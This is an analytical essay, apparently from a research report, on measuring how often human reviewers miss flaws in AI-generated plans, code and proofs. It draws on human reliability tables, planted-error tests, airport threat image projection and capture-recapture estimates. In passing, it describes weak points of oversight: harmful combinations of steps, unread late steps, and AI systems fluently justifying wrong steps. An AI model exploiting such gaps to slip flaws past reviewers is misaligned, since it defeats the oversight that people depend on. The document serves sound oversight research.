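An AI critic looks for faults in another system's work and reports them to the reviewer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and AI-written code. The critics also invented problems, so a critic can lower the miss rate while raising the false alarm rate.

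Recchia and colleagues gave half their participants AI-written arguments for both possible answers before they talked with the chatbot. These participants did better than the others when the chatbot was wrong. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, and there was no statistically significant benefit. People who had read both arguments moved less towards the chatbot's answer in general, so at least part of the gain may have come from greater suspicion rather than better judgement.

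In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people judged disputed factual claims more accurately after a debate (70%) than after consulting a single AI adviser. Overall accuracy does not separate misses from false alarms, so this figure does not give a miss rate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also found that debate helped people, in a test with questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries.

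In mathematics, AI critics have caught errors that earlier reviewers missed. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers the theorems of 50 papers, which people translated into a computer-checkable language and reviewed. AI audits then found mistakes in the translations of 11 papers. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that the checking tool OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven preprints that OpenAI had released after internal review. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after revision.

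AI critics miss errors as well. In another case in the same notes, three AI reviews found nothing wrong with a repaired proof, but OSVerify then found an error that invalidated it. Human and AI critics can also raise false alarms. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of ten AI-generated results and found no surviving substantive error in a main result. One assessment had reported an error that appeared only because software lost a symbol when extracting the text from a PDF.

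None of these mathematical cases gives a miss rate, because nobody knows how many errors the proofs contained. They do suggest that a useful critic would supply an example on which an assertion fails, since a reviewer can check the example but can only trust or ignore a general criticism. In a follow-up to Kaufman and Murali's experiment, participants judged an assertion to be wrong in 29 cases, and in 18 of those they worked through an example on which it failed.

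### Workload and the revert rate

AI also increases the amount of work that people must review, whereas reviewers in an experiment have nothing else to do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double its output with AI. By April 2026, the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer had risen to 2.09 times its earlier level, and the load on each reviewer had doubled.

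The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar trend across 224 organisations, where review comments per thousand lines of code fell by about half from early 2024.

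Yet the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change, known as reverts, declined slightly at the company. It would be easy to conclude that reviewers were missing no more than before. A revert rate can't show this, because it depends on three things at once:

revert rate ≈ flaw rate × miss rate × share of missed flaws that someone later notices and reverts

Suppose 10% of changes are flawed, reviewers miss 30% of those, and a third of the missed flaws lead to a revert, so the revert rate is 1%. If better AI tools halve the flaw rate to 5% but hurried reviewers miss 60% of the flawed changes, the revert rate is still 1%, although the miss rate has doubled. If the company also makes twice as many changes, twice as many flawed ones get through.

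He and colleagues caution that reverts miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems, and that a growing number of pull requests dilutes the revert share. They reasonably read their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also found that AI-written changes took about 20% longer than comparable ones to get from the first human review to approval and drew slightly more comments, so the remaining reviewers were not simply approving them without scrutiny.

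We therefore don't yet know whether doubling the load raises the miss rate, but the experiments give some reason to expect it. Kaufman and Murali's programmers spent 123 seconds on the wrong assertions they caught and 97 seconds on those they accepted. Dissanayake's participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though part of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code.

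### Misses per step, and stronger AI

None of these experiments measured how often people miss errors in individual plan steps. People judged a whole plan, a finished answer or a piece of code. Anthropic's test, in which most paid testers let a plainly dangerous command through, comes closer to step-by-step approval. But it used only one kind of command, so it can't give a rate for the many kinds of flaw in a plan. The gap matters because stepwise oversight is common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 AI systems in use, of which 68% run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes.

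*Plan-Then-Execute* allows a rough estimate of the miss rate, because some participants also had to approve each action as the AI carried out its plan. In a travel task, the plan was sound but the AI usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. The task failed 94% of the time when the AI ran alone and 77% of the time when people approved each action. Approval therefore prevented only about 18% of the failures, a miss rate of roughly 0.82. This rate includes people who noticed the problem but failed to correct it, and it comes from one task and an old model.

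None of these experiments has given the same people the same tasks with weaker and stronger AI systems to see whether the miss rate rises. Indirect evidence suggests it will. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier, more optimistic study and concluded that its participants had probably done well because they knew things the model did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* summarises work which found that larger models produce output that is harder to criticise, and that several oversight methods, including debate, became less successful as the system under review grew stronger. Larger models were also better critics, which could offset some of this effect.

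The miss rate can rise even if reviewers get no worse, because a better agent may make fewer of the errors that are easy to catch. In Dissanayake's experiment, participants failed to resolve the easiest silent defect 25% of the time and the hardest 92% of the time. At those rates, if an agent produces 100 of each, 117 of the 200 get through, a miss rate of 59%. If a better agent makes only 10 of the easy errors but still makes 100 of the hard ones, about 95 of the 110 get through, a miss rate of 86%. The better agent's work is still safer overall, since fewer flaws survive.

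## Estimating the miss rate for a 40-step AI plan from the tables

None of the experiments on AI output measured how often a reviewer passes a flawed step in a plan. An analyst might instead estimate that rate from the tables in THERP, HEART or SPAR-H. Suppose a hospital is moving its patient records to a new system. An AI has drafted a 40-step plan, and one database engineer must approve or reject each step before it runs. If we assume each step has a 4% chance of being flawed, the plan will have 1.6 flawed steps on average.

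If *m* is the miss rate, the chance that any one step is flawed and gets approved is 0.04*m*. The chance that at least one flawed step passes is then

1 − (1 − 0.04*m*)⁴⁰

| Miss rate | Chance that at least one flawed step passes |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.6% |
| 0.05 | 7.7% |
| 0.10 | 15% |
| 0.20 | 27% |
| 0.50 | 55% |
| 1 (no review) | 80% |

Doubling the flaw rate from 4% to 8% has the same effect as doubling the miss rate. If the miss rate starts at 0.10, either change raises the chance that the reviewer misses at least one flawed step from 15% to 27%.

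### Twelve defensible classifications

The analyst now has to decide what kind of task the engineer is doing. Each method allows at least four answers.

| Method | Classification | Miss rate | Chance that at least one flawed step passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| THERP | Hands-on check | 0.01 | 1.6% |
| THERP | Special, one-of-a-kind check | 0.05 | 7.7% |
| THERP | Routine check with written materials | 0.10 | 15% |
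| THERP | Routine check without written materials | 0.20 | 27% |
| HEART | Routine, low-skill task | 0.02 | 3% |
| HEART | Fairly simple task done quickly | 0.09 | 13% |
| HEART | Complex task | 0.16 | 23% |
| HEART | Complex task, somewhat unfamiliar | 0.42 | 49% |
| SPAR-H | Action | 0.001 | 0.2% |
| SPAR-H | Diagnosis | 0.01 | 1.6% |
| SPAR-H | Diagnosis, high complexity | 0.05 | 7.7% |
| SPAR-H | Diagnosis, high complexity and low experience | 0.50 | 55% |

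Under THERP, a miss rate of 0.10 seems to fit because the AI's plan is a written list. But the list may contain the error, so 0.20 fits better if nobody has written an independent account of what the steps should be. The check is also one of a kind, since a hospital rarely changes its records system, although it may feel routine by the thirtieth step. If the engineer runs each step on a copy of the database and counts the records afterwards, the check is hands-on.

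HEART's 0.42 is for a complex task in which unfamiliarity has a tenth of its full effect and so multiplies the human error probability by 2.6. Under SPAR-H, an analyst could classify comparing a file name with a list as an action and judging anything less obvious as a diagnosis.

The results run from 0.2% to 55%. The handbook's uncertainty bounds don't solve this problem. Bell and Swain describe them as covering the situations in which a particular action might occur, so they allow for variation within a classification but not for doubt about which classification is right. For routine checking with written materials alone, the bounds of 0.05 to 0.5 widen the 15% estimate to a range of 7.7% to 55%.

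Adhikari, Bayley and colleagues (2009) report in *Human Reliability Analysis: A Review and Critique* that two members of their project got inconsistent answers when they applied the basic and extended forms of CREAM to the same situation.

The analyst must also decide what counts as one task. In the table above, each step is a separate task. If the analyst treats the review of the whole plan as one complex task, the HEP of 0.16 is the chance that the engineer misses at least one flaw in a flawed plan. Since 80% of plans are flawed, the chance that a plan passes review with a flaw is 0.80 × 0.16, or 13%, compared with 23% when the same HEP applies to each step.

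### When errors share a cause

The formula assumes that flaws occur independently from step to step, and that the engineer's misses do too. If the engineer instead reviews nine plans in ten perfectly and approves every step of the tenth without reading it, the miss rate is still 0.10 on average, but the chance that a plan is approved with at least one undetected flaw falls from 15% to 8%. Those plans contain about two undetected flaws each on average, instead of just over one. The effect is similar when flaws cluster in a single plan, for example because the AI system misreads one instruction and gets many steps wrong.

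A cause that affects both the AI system and the reviewer is more dangerous because it raises the miss rate itself. Suppose half the flaws come from out-of-date documentation of the old records system, and the engineer relies on it too. If the engineer misses 90% of those flaws and 10% of the others, the overall miss rate is 0.50. The chance that at least one flawed step in the 40-step plan passes review is then 55%, while an analyst who took 0.10 from THERP would report 15%.

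### Testing the assumptions step by step

Bell and Swain list the conditions that apply to the handbook's HEPs unless otherwise stated. The plant is operating normally, and staff are at the stress level where they work best. They are licensed or otherwise qualified and have at least six months in their current jobs. Administrative control is about average for the industry. Nobody has to wear protective clothing, and the control room has adequate light, quiet and comfort.

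The engineer works at a desk and so meets the last two conditions. The other conditions need testing, as do four premises from elsewhere in the method. Swain and Guttmann assumed that a checker can see an item's state directly and usually knows what an error would look like. Most of the HEPs in the tables are for actions that follow a rule. Bell and Swain exclude sabotage and assume that staff act in what they believe are the plant's best interests, so the method assumes that nobody has deliberately made an error look correct.

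Three invented steps from the hospital's plan show how much depends on the kind of flaw:

- A routine step copies scanned letters to a folder, but the file path is wrong.
- A step that needs technical judgement merges patient records that share a surname, date of birth and address, which would combine the records of twins.
- A step beyond the engineer's expertise translates old drug codes into new ones, and turns a slow-release tablet into the ordinary tablet of the same drug.

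| Premise | File path | Merging records | Drug codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checker can see the state directly | Yes, given a list of correct paths | No | No |
| The error is well defined | Yes | Partly | Yes, to a pharmacist |
| The checker is experienced and under normal stress | Usually | Depends on the engineer and the deadline | No |
| The check follows a rule | Yes | No | No |
| Nothing makes the error look right | Mostly | No | No |

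**Visible state.** The engineer can catch the wrong path by comparing it with the hospital's list of folders. Without that list, even this flaw is invisible, because one plausible folder name looks as good as another. The engineer can see the merging rule but not its effect on twins, and can read both drug codes without seeing anything wrong.

The errors differ in how well defined they are. A path is either right or wrong, but whether a merging rule is acceptable depends on how many false matches the hospital will tolerate, which nobody may have decided. The drug error is clear-cut, but only to someone who knows that the two tablets release the drug at different rates.

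**Experience and stress.** Experience is harder to allow for than stress. Few database engineers have spent six months approving AI-written plans for hospitals, even if many have six months in their jobs. THERP has values for novices, but a novice operator has trained for the job, while the engineer has no training in pharmacy. To allow for stress, such as when the old system goes offline on Friday night and the clinics open on Monday, the analyst can double the HEP, as Bell and Swain do for step-by-step tasks under moderately high stress. That raises the miss rate from 0.10 to 0.20 and the chance of an undetected flaw from 15% to 27%.

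The engineer can compare a path with a list by following a rule, but no procedure prompts them to think of twins, which they must do to find the flaw in the merging step. Bell and Swain treat errors of interpretation separately and refer analysts to new models of diagnosis in the 1983 handbook. They also write that analysts mostly assess whether staff follow a directive correctly and only occasionally consider acts outside it. An AI-generated plan can include a step that nobody asked for, such as deleting old audit logs to free space, and the reviewer must notice that it doesn't belong.

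A technician who leaves a valve open does not usually write a justification for it. An AI system often does justify its errors, and a fluent explanation can make a wrong step look right. The premise that errors come without a justification can therefore fail even when the AI does not intend to deceive anyone. Deliberate deception would fall under sabotage, which Bell and Swain set aside.

*AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) summarises a randomised study of clinicians in 13 American states. Accurate AI advice raised their diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it to 11.3 points below baseline. Adding explanations to the biased advice left accuracy 9.1 points below baseline, which was not a statistically significant improvement. An error rate for clinicians working alone would therefore have underestimated their errors when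 they read biased advice. An HEP taken from people checking valves could likewise underestimate the errors of people reviewing AI-generated plans.

**Administrative control.** Bell and Swain concede that deciding whether a plant is close to the industry average is "highly subjective" and takes experience of several plants. Nobody has established such an average for people who review AI-generated plans. If the engineer reads the first 30 steps with a miss rate of 0.10 and approves the last ten unread, the chance that a flawed step passes rises from 15% to 41%.

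The premises hold well enough for the file path if the engineer has a list and uses it. They mostly fail for the other two steps, so applying one table value to all 40 steps hides most of the risk. Suppose 25 steps resemble the file path, 12 the merging rule and 3 the drug codes, with miss rates of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90. The 0.10 comes from a table, the 0.50 is close to the rates in several experiments on AI output, and the 0.90 is a guess. If each step is equally likely to be flawed, the chance that a flawed step passes is 28%, and the 15 harder steps account for more than three-quarters of the flaws that get through.

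### Flaws that no single step shows

Reviewers can't detect a missing backup or a bad order of steps by checking each step on its own. Suppose step 12 turns off allergy warnings in the old records system, step 30 opens the new system's prescribing screen, and step 36 loads the allergy records. A migration needs all three steps, but in this order, doctors who prescribe between steps 30 and 36 get no warning about a patient's allergies.

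An engineer who judges each step by itself will approve all three. For harm of this kind, the step-level miss rate is close to 1, whichever table the analyst uses. It may be slightly lower because an attentive engineer might remember step 12 when reading step 30. But a 40-step plan contains 780 pairs of steps and 9,880 sets of three, so nobody can check every combination from memory.

The 4% flaw rate doesn't include harmful combinations of steps that are each fine alone. If 5% of plans contain such a combination, a reviewer who checks only individual steps will let at least 5% of plans do harm, even if they catch every flawed step. With a miss rate of 0.10 for flawed steps, the chance that the reviewer misses at least one problem in a plan rises from 15% to 19%.

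An error in one step can also spread to later steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* distinguishes contamination, in which an AI agent keeps and reuses a wrong result, from a cascade, in which one error influences several later events. Suppose step 3 compiles a list of current patients but leaves out newborns who don't yet have a patient number, and steps 4 to 20 copy the records of everyone on the list. Those 17 steps handle the list correctly, so if the engineer misses the flaw at step 3, reading the later steps carefully is unlikely to reveal it.

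Stein also points out that if an AI system makes the same mistake in many findings, people who review the findings one at a time may never see the common cause. In the hospital's plan, a code misread the same way in six steps could even look reassuring, because the steps would agree.

### The case for a rough estimate

A defender of the tables can reply that human reliability analysis has always borrowed numbers from other settings. Bell and Swain acknowledge that most of the handbook's HEPs were extrapolated from tasks outside nuclear plants that were "behaviorally similar" to tasks inside them. The handbook could not have been written if the method had required data from the exact job. A rough number with wide bounds can still help a hospital choose between ways of reviewing a plan, which is the use Swain and Guttmann had in mind.

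Bell and Swain's idea of similarity is stricter than this reply suggests. They consider two tasks similar if both involve the same types of cues, interpretations, responses and responsibilities, so that the main difference may be the name of the facility. Checking a file path against a list meets that standard fairly well. Spotting the problem with twins requires a kind of interpretation that checking a valve does not, so the handbook's reason for extrapolating doesn't cover it.

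Comparing designs also works less well when they help with different kinds of flaw. Suppose the hospital can afford one improvement. A better checklist would halve the miss rate on the 25 routine steps, and realistic test records would halve it on the 12 judgement steps.

| Miss rate assumed for judgement steps | Extra flaws the checklist catches per 100 plans | Extra flaws the test records catch per 100 plans |
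|---|---|---|
| 0.10, the same as for routine steps | 5 | 2.4 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 12 |

An analyst who uses THERP's 0.10 for every step will recommend the checklist. But if the engineer misses half of the flaws that need judgement, the test records are more than twice as effective as the checklist. The error in the 0.10 figure doesn't cancel out of this comparison, because it is much larger for steps that need judgement than for routine ones. The tables are more reliable for comparing two checklists that cover the same routine steps.

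Bell and Swain also tell analysts to use better data than the handbook's whenever they can find it, so the reply is no longer persuasive once someone has measured the error rate for the task.

### Familiar tasks and novel ones

French, Bedford and colleagues (2011), in *Human Reliability Analysis: A Critique and Review for Managers*, object to the use of HRA far beyond the tasks it was built for. They sort decisions using Cynefin, a scheme by the management theorist David Snowden. In the "known" space, people understand cause and effect and can respond with practised actions. In the "knowable" space, they understand the general relationships but must gather data on the case at hand. In the "complex" space, so many causes interact that people may be able to explain an outcome only afterwards. In the "chaotic" space, they can't make out cause and effect.

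French and colleagues think that existing quantitative methods suit the known space and perhaps the knowable one. They think no one can yet calculate a trustworthy probability of failure for systems in which people may have to act in the other two. The file path belongs in the known space, and the merging rule probably belongs in the knowable one. The combined effect of 40 changes on a working hospital may well be complex.

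They also reject the habit of analysing each part of a system separately and assuming that the results describe the whole. The allergy example fits this objection closely, and so does their calculation for an organisation with seven safety barriers that each fail one time in ten. If the barriers were independent, all seven would fail together once in ten million times. In practice, tired staff or a shared belief can weaken several at once, and people may take less care with one barrier because they trust the others.

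Their example is a leak at a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in Britain, which staff discovered in 2005. Signs of a problem had been available for months, but staff ignored them or explained them away because they believed the plant, which was fairly modern, could not leak. A hospital that adds an automatic test, a human reviewer and a supervisor's signature to its migration could lose the benefit of all three if everyone involved believes the AI system doesn't make serious mistakes.

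French and colleagues still see value in HRA. They separate summative uses, which produce a probability for a regulator or buyer, from formative uses, which help people find weaknesses and redesign the work. They expect more from the formative uses. On this view, the hospital gains more from noticing that no reviewer understands drug codes than from a figure of 15%.

French and colleagues' case against numbers is strongest where the analyst must predict behaviour from a model, and weaker where someone can give many reviewers the same flawed plans and count the misses, because counting does not require a theory of why people err. They suggest that simulations could supply data on new systems, though only for known and knowable tasks. A test would still leave out any flaw that nobody had thought to include.

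Shin and Kim (2026) make a similar argument about nuclear operators. In slides for a safety workshop, they write that HEPs suited operators who handled equipment directly in accident scenarios that analysts had defined beforehand. Operators now increasingly supervise automation. In one reactor design, a timer starts the emergency cooling eight hours after a shutdown unless an operator blocks it. The operator can fail to block cooling that isn't needed or block cooling that is, and can make two corresponding errors when deciding whether to release a block. Shin and Kim propose identifying such unsafe control actions and the information that operators need to avoid them, instead of calculating one HEP for one expected action.

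*AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) takes the opposite view of how much AI changes. Bye, who works at the Halden project in Norway, argues that the person's role towards the technology matters, not how engineers built it. Most modern HRA methods start from the human, so he thinks analysts can still use them to study that role. He suspects that AI may not introduce failure modes that ordinary automation lacks.

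This is a good defence of the methods' questions, such as what the reviewer must detect, understand and decide, but not of their numbers. Bye himself asks whether people who have only ever monitored and reviewed will keep the ability to do either well, and whether there can be "human oversight without human insight". The engineer approving drug codes oversees that step only formally.

### Published uses of HRA for AI oversight

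No known published study uses HRA to estimate how often a person reviewing an AI-generated plan approves a flawed step. The closest is *NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026), which describes an AI assistant for nuclear control rooms and a trial of it on a simulator. One part of the system diagnoses the event from plant data, and another finds the relevant procedure. A third simulates the operator's thinking to predict delays and confusion, while a language model estimates the operator's HEP using the theory behind IDHEAS-ECA. If the estimated risk exceeds a threshold, the system must ask a person to approve its suggestion before acting.

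The HEP in this design helps decide when to require approval, but it does not estimate how well the person will judge the suggestion. Using it this way could even conflict with good review, because a high HEP may mean that the operator is overloaded and therefore less able to catch a mistake in the AI's advice.

Other work discusses the problem without estimating an HEP for it. Stein treats over-reliance on AI in nuclear safety reviews as a problem of human and organisational reliability, and his central question is whether anyone will catch the AI's errors. Xiao and colleagues' 2025 review of HRA and AI mainly covers the reverse relationship, in which AI helps analysts estimate human error or monitors operators for fatigue and overload.

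An unsigned, undated wiki on nuclear safety comes closer to a method, though it is a weak source. Its page *PSA Integration* proposes an event tree with four outcomes, depending on whether the AI's advice is right and whether the operator follows it. Another page, *IDHEAS-ECA*, models the AI system as a member of the operator's team. But according to the wiki's overview of HRA, all its values for AI-assisted operation are illustrative, because no one has data on operators working with language models in nuclear settings.

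Until such data exist, *PSA Integration* recommends starting with pessimistic values and asking whether the AI system would still bring a net benefit. The hospital could do this without choosing among the twelve classifications. At a miss rate of 0.50, more than half of its plans would still contain a flawed step after review. If the hospital can't accept that, it needs another safeguard or evidence that its engineer's miss rate is lower.

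## Measuring a reviewer's miss rate with planted errors

The hospital could measure its engineer's miss rate instead of choosing one from a table. Someone inserts known flaws into real plans, the engineer reviews those plans in the usual way, and the hospital counts how many of the flaws the engineer misses. Many of the experiments on spreadsheets, code and AI output also used planted errors, but their miss rates are for other people doing other tasks.

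In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) recommend planted-error tests for staff who review the work of AI agents inside AI companies. Their organisation, Apollo Research, has planted failures to test automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but they report no published test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Some other fields already require such tests. American clinical laboratories, for example, must process samples whose known results are withheld from staff, or face sanctions.

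### Running the test

Someone other than the reviewer chooses the flaws. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) suggest using invented failures, known bad outputs, and replays of near misses. Each flaw needs checking before use, because if an alteration is harmless, the test will count a correct approval as a miss. *Tampered ML* (2026) describes one way to check flaws planted in machine-learning experiments. Validators see the original and altered designs side by side and pick the sounder one. They then learn what the flaw is and judge whether it is fair and consequential.

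The AI system's explanation must also fit the altered step. If the step has a new file path but the explanation still gives the old one, the reviewer can catch the planted error by noticing the mismatch, which a real error might not have.

The company can tell reviewers that it plants errors, but not when or where. Reviewers should work at their normal pace and load, and give a reason for each rejection, since people can reject a flawed step for the wrong reason. The company must also decide what counts as a catch. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs, but revised their own ratings in only 21% of cases with a planted error. In plan review, a planted error should count as caught only if the review would have stopped the flawed step from running.

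Counting false alarms takes more work because some of the unaltered steps that a reviewer rejects will contain real flaws. Someone with enough time and knowledge has to judge whether each of these rejections was correct.

Finally, the software must restore the original step before anything runs, whether or not the reviewer caught the planted flaw. The reviewer must then review the restored step, because they have seen only the altered version.

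### Threat images in airport screening

Airports have tested screeners this way for at least two decades. Their method, threat image projection, inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was planted. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the planted image. The idea predates airport screening, and Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

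Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed nearly 1.2 million responses from 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They first asked how many images it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. To answer this, they measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than luck in who got easy images.

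About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. Decisions about individuals, such as compulsory retraining, need at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Reaching 0.9 required 357 images per screener in the first half-year and would have required 728 in the last, more than any screener saw. By then, average scores had risen above 90%, which left little difference between screeners to measure.

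Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the items. A screener who scored one standard deviation higher on projected images had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test, so projected images measure a relevant skill. But hit rates were higher on projected images than in covert tests, and Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener who scores 90% on projected images to find 90% of real threats.

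Part of the gap may come from unrealistic images. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images and judged that 34% contained a visible artefact or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners can also get used to images they see repeatedly. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* therefore recommends a large library of threats that represent the items screeners need to find.

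Continuous testing can also show when performance falls. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, cites a study in which the hit rate under high workload dropped by 2% after ten minutes and then fell increasingly fast. Reid and colleagues suggest tracking the detection rate for planted errors alongside measures such as approvals per hour, so a company can limit each reviewer's load.

### How many planted errors it takes

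Suppose the engineer catches all 30 planted errors. The observed miss rate is zero, but a reviewer with a true miss rate of 9.5% would catch all 30 about one time in twenty. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is therefore still about 10%. In general, the bound after *n* planted errors with no misses is the value of *m* that solves

(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the approximation 3/*n* to surgeons who report no complications from an operation so far.

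| Planted errors, none missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

Showing that a reviewer misses fewer than 1% of errors takes 299 planted errors if the reviewer catches them all, or 473 if the reviewer misses one. An analyst who uses THERP's value of 0.01 for hands-on checking is therefore assuming a miss rate that few companies have the resources to verify.

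Showing that a miss rate is high takes much less data. If the engineer misses 12 of 30 planted errors, the observed rate is 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.25 to 0.58. A reviewer with a true miss rate of 0.10 would miss 12 or more only about once in 65,000 tests of this size. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points either way would take about 370 planted errors.

These calculations apply only to the kinds of flaw that the company planted. Planting thirty wrong file paths doesn't show how often reviewers miss errors in the rules for merging patient records. Adding reviewers doesn't make up for a narrow choice of flaws. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a study that planted nine major errors in scientific papers and sent three papers to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. More than 400 people reviewed each paper, and on average they found between 2.58 and 3.0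 of the nine errors, a miss rate of about 0.7. With so many reviewers, that rate is precise for those nine errors, but it could have been very different for another nine.

### Starting from a table value

The hospital can still use THERP's 0.10 as a starting estimate and update it with test results. A Beta distribution conveniently describes uncertainty about a probability. Beta(*a*, *b*) has a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*) and counts as much as *a* misses and *b* catches. Beta(1, 9) therefore has a mean of 0.10 and counts as much as ten planted errors. After 12 misses and 18 catches, the analyst adds the counts to get Beta(13, 27), whose mean is 13/40, or 0.325.

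The table below shows how quickly the data outweigh the starting estimate if the engineer keeps missing 40% of the planted errors. The last column uses Beta(5, 5) as the starting estimate, which has the same weight but a mean of 0.50, close to the miss rates in several experiments on AI output.

| Planted errors | Misses | Estimate starting from 0.10 | Estimate starting from 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
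| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 30 | 12 | 0.325 | 0.425 |
| 100 | 40 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| 300 | 120 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

The weight of ten is a choice, and an analyst who trusted the handbook more might start from Beta(10, 90), which also has a mean of 0.10. The same 12 misses in 30 would then raise the estimate only to 0.17. That prior would be hard to defend, because even Beta(1, 9) gives only a 0.2% chance that the miss rate exceeds THERP's upper bound of 0.5, and the handbook allows a larger chance that a value falls outside its bounds.

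The starting estimate matters most when the reviewer misses nothing. After 30 catches in a row, an analyst who started from a miss rate of 0.10 would estimate 0.025, and one who started from 0.50 would estimate 0.125. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using the 95% upper bound to be safe can backfire when the bound goes into a later decision. Suppose one engineer catches all 30 planted errors and another misses 15 of 300. The upper bounds are 9.5% and just under 8%, so a hospital that compared bounds would choose the second engineer. The estimates based on a Beta(1, 9) prior are 2.5% and 5.2%, so a hospital that compared those would choose the first.

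### Telling good judgement from suspicion

A reviewer who rejects every step has a miss rate of zero but also rejects every sound step, so the miss rate alone doesn't show how well a reviewer detects errors. Signal detection theory separates sensitivity, which is how well a person tells flawed steps from sound ones, from the criterion, which is how much evidence they need to reject a step. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that studies of AI assistance usually report accuracy or agreement with the AI system, and that neither measure reveals a shift in the criterion.

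*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formulas. If *H* is the hit rate (one minus the miss rate) and *F* is the false alarm rate, then

sensitivity *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Sensitivity is the gap between the average suspicion scores of flawed and sound steps in the model used earlier to explain the effect of rare targets. A positive criterion means that the person is reluctant to reject.

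| Reviewer | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant to reject | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Equally able, more suspicious | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Rejects 95% of steps at random | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | −1.64 |
| Experts in *EduPanel* | 0.56 | 0.10 | 1.13 | 0.72 |

The random reviewer has the lowest miss rate in the table even though it cannot recognise flaws. The experts in *EduPanel* had some ability to recognise them, but at that sensitivity they would have to reject 56% of correct outputs to reduce their miss rate to 0.10. They need better information or training more than a warning to be careful.

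The formulas don't work if a reviewer catches every planted error, because *z*(1) is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of errors caught and 1 to the number planted, so 30 out of 30 becomes 30.5/31, or 0.984.

The best criterion for rejecting a step depends on the flaw rate and on how bad each kind of mistake is. At a flaw rate of 4%, there are 24 sound steps for every flawed one. If missing a flaw is 24 times as bad as rejecting a sound step, the engineer should reject any step that looks more typical of flawed steps than of sound ones. If missing a flaw is even worse than that, the engineer should reject on weaker evidence.

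### Estimating the flaws that two reviewers missed

Even without planted errors, two reviewers can give a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. The method comes from biology, where researchers estimate an animal population by marking and releasing some animals, then counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Software researchers adopted it in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004).

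Suppose two engineers review the same plans separately. One finds 18 flaws and the other finds 15, with 12 in common. The second engineer found 12 of the first engineer's 18, or two-thirds. If the second engineer also found two-thirds of all the flaws, the total is 15 ÷ ⅔, or 22.5. Written as a formula, this is

18 × 15 / 12 = 22.5

Together the two engineers found 18 + 15 − 12 = 21 different flaws, so an estimated 1.5 remain. The second engineer missed 6 of the 18 flaws the first found, a miss rate of about 0.33, and the first missed 3 of the 15 the second found, a miss rate of 0.20.

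The calculation assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the engineers' misses are independent. If the plans also contained ten flaws that neither engineer could recognise, the counts of 18, 15 and 12 would not change, so the estimate would still be 1.5 remaining flaws when the true number was about 11.5.

*Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) measured this bias in simulated inspections of documents with 30 defects. In one set of simulations, each inspector had a 72% chance of finding each easy defect and an 8% chance of finding each hard one.

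| Hard defects among the 30 | Median estimate of the total | Average number found |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 28 |
| 10 | 21 | 20 |
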